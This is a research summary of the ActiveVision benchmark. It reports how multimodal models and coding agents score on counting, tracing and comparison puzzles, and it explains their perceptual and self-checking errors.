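*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 tasks, with five images each, that cannot be solved from a single look or crop. Depending on the task, the model must count things scattered over the whole image, follow a rope or maze path from one end to the other, or compare shapes in different parts of the picture. A program drew each puzzle, so the answer was certain, and an image generator then redrew it as a realistic scene, for example by turning tangled curves into ropes on driftwood. When the researchers removed the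 images, GPT-5.5 got two of the 85 questions right.

| Reader | Correct answers out of 85, no tools |
|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 81.7 (96.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 (10.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 (5.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (4.7%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 (3.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 (2.4%) |

The people's high score suggests that the redrawing rarely spoiled an answer. The models' mistakes differed by type of task. When counting, they gave totals that were too low, and by more as the true number grew. When listing points along a path, they usually went wrong in the first step or two, and none of 18 runs produced a complete correct list. On two comparison tasks, they missed at least 73% of the real differences, mostly by saying that things were the same.

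Longer reasoning barely helped. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting multiplied the cost per question nearly a hundredfold and raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost. Reasoning in text may suit such tasks poorly, since the researchers designed the shapes and paths to be hard to describe in words. Shahgir and colleagues found that written reasoning hurt performance on shapes without names, and that training on the comparison itself fixed much of the weakness.

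All of these models now have successors. GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of HumanSightBench's line-tracing questions, with three tries at each, so newer models may do much better on at least some ActiveVision tasks.

### When the model writes its own vision code

Code can replace some kinds of looking. For example, a program can find every green pixel, group the ones that touch and count the groups. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the same 85 questions to three coding agents, which could write and run programs and view the results.

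| Agent | Correct | Tool calls per question | Output tokens per question | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 37.6% | 34 | 22,900 | 12.5 | $2.74 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 24.7% | 53 | 52,200 | 14.7 | $4.23 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 50.6% | 39 | 44,900 | 13.9 | $7.63 |
| People, without tools | 96.1% | – | – | 0.6 | – |

Code raised every model's score, and Fable 5's rose the most, from 3.5% to 50.6%. The agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure how well it matches. They got 43–66% of those questions right. They did worse at tracing, where Codex solved one of 25 questions, Opus 4.8 solved three and Fable 5 solved ten. No agent solved any of the five questions about counting tangled loops.

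The programs often failed because the images looked real. In one puzzle, the agent had to count the areas enclosed by a network of strands laid on cobblestones. For a connected network, the number of enclosed areas is

areas = strands − junctions + 1

The network had 77 strands and 68 junctions, so the answer was 10. Codex's program used the right formula, but it confused the strands with cracks between the stones and found only 67 strands and 56 junctions, which gave 12.

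The agents also failed to catch such mistakes when they checked their work. In a hedge maze, Claude Code's program treated a shadowed hedge as a path and connected two openings that had no path between them. The agent drew the supposed route over the maze, looked at the picture, and wrote that the route never crossed a hedge.
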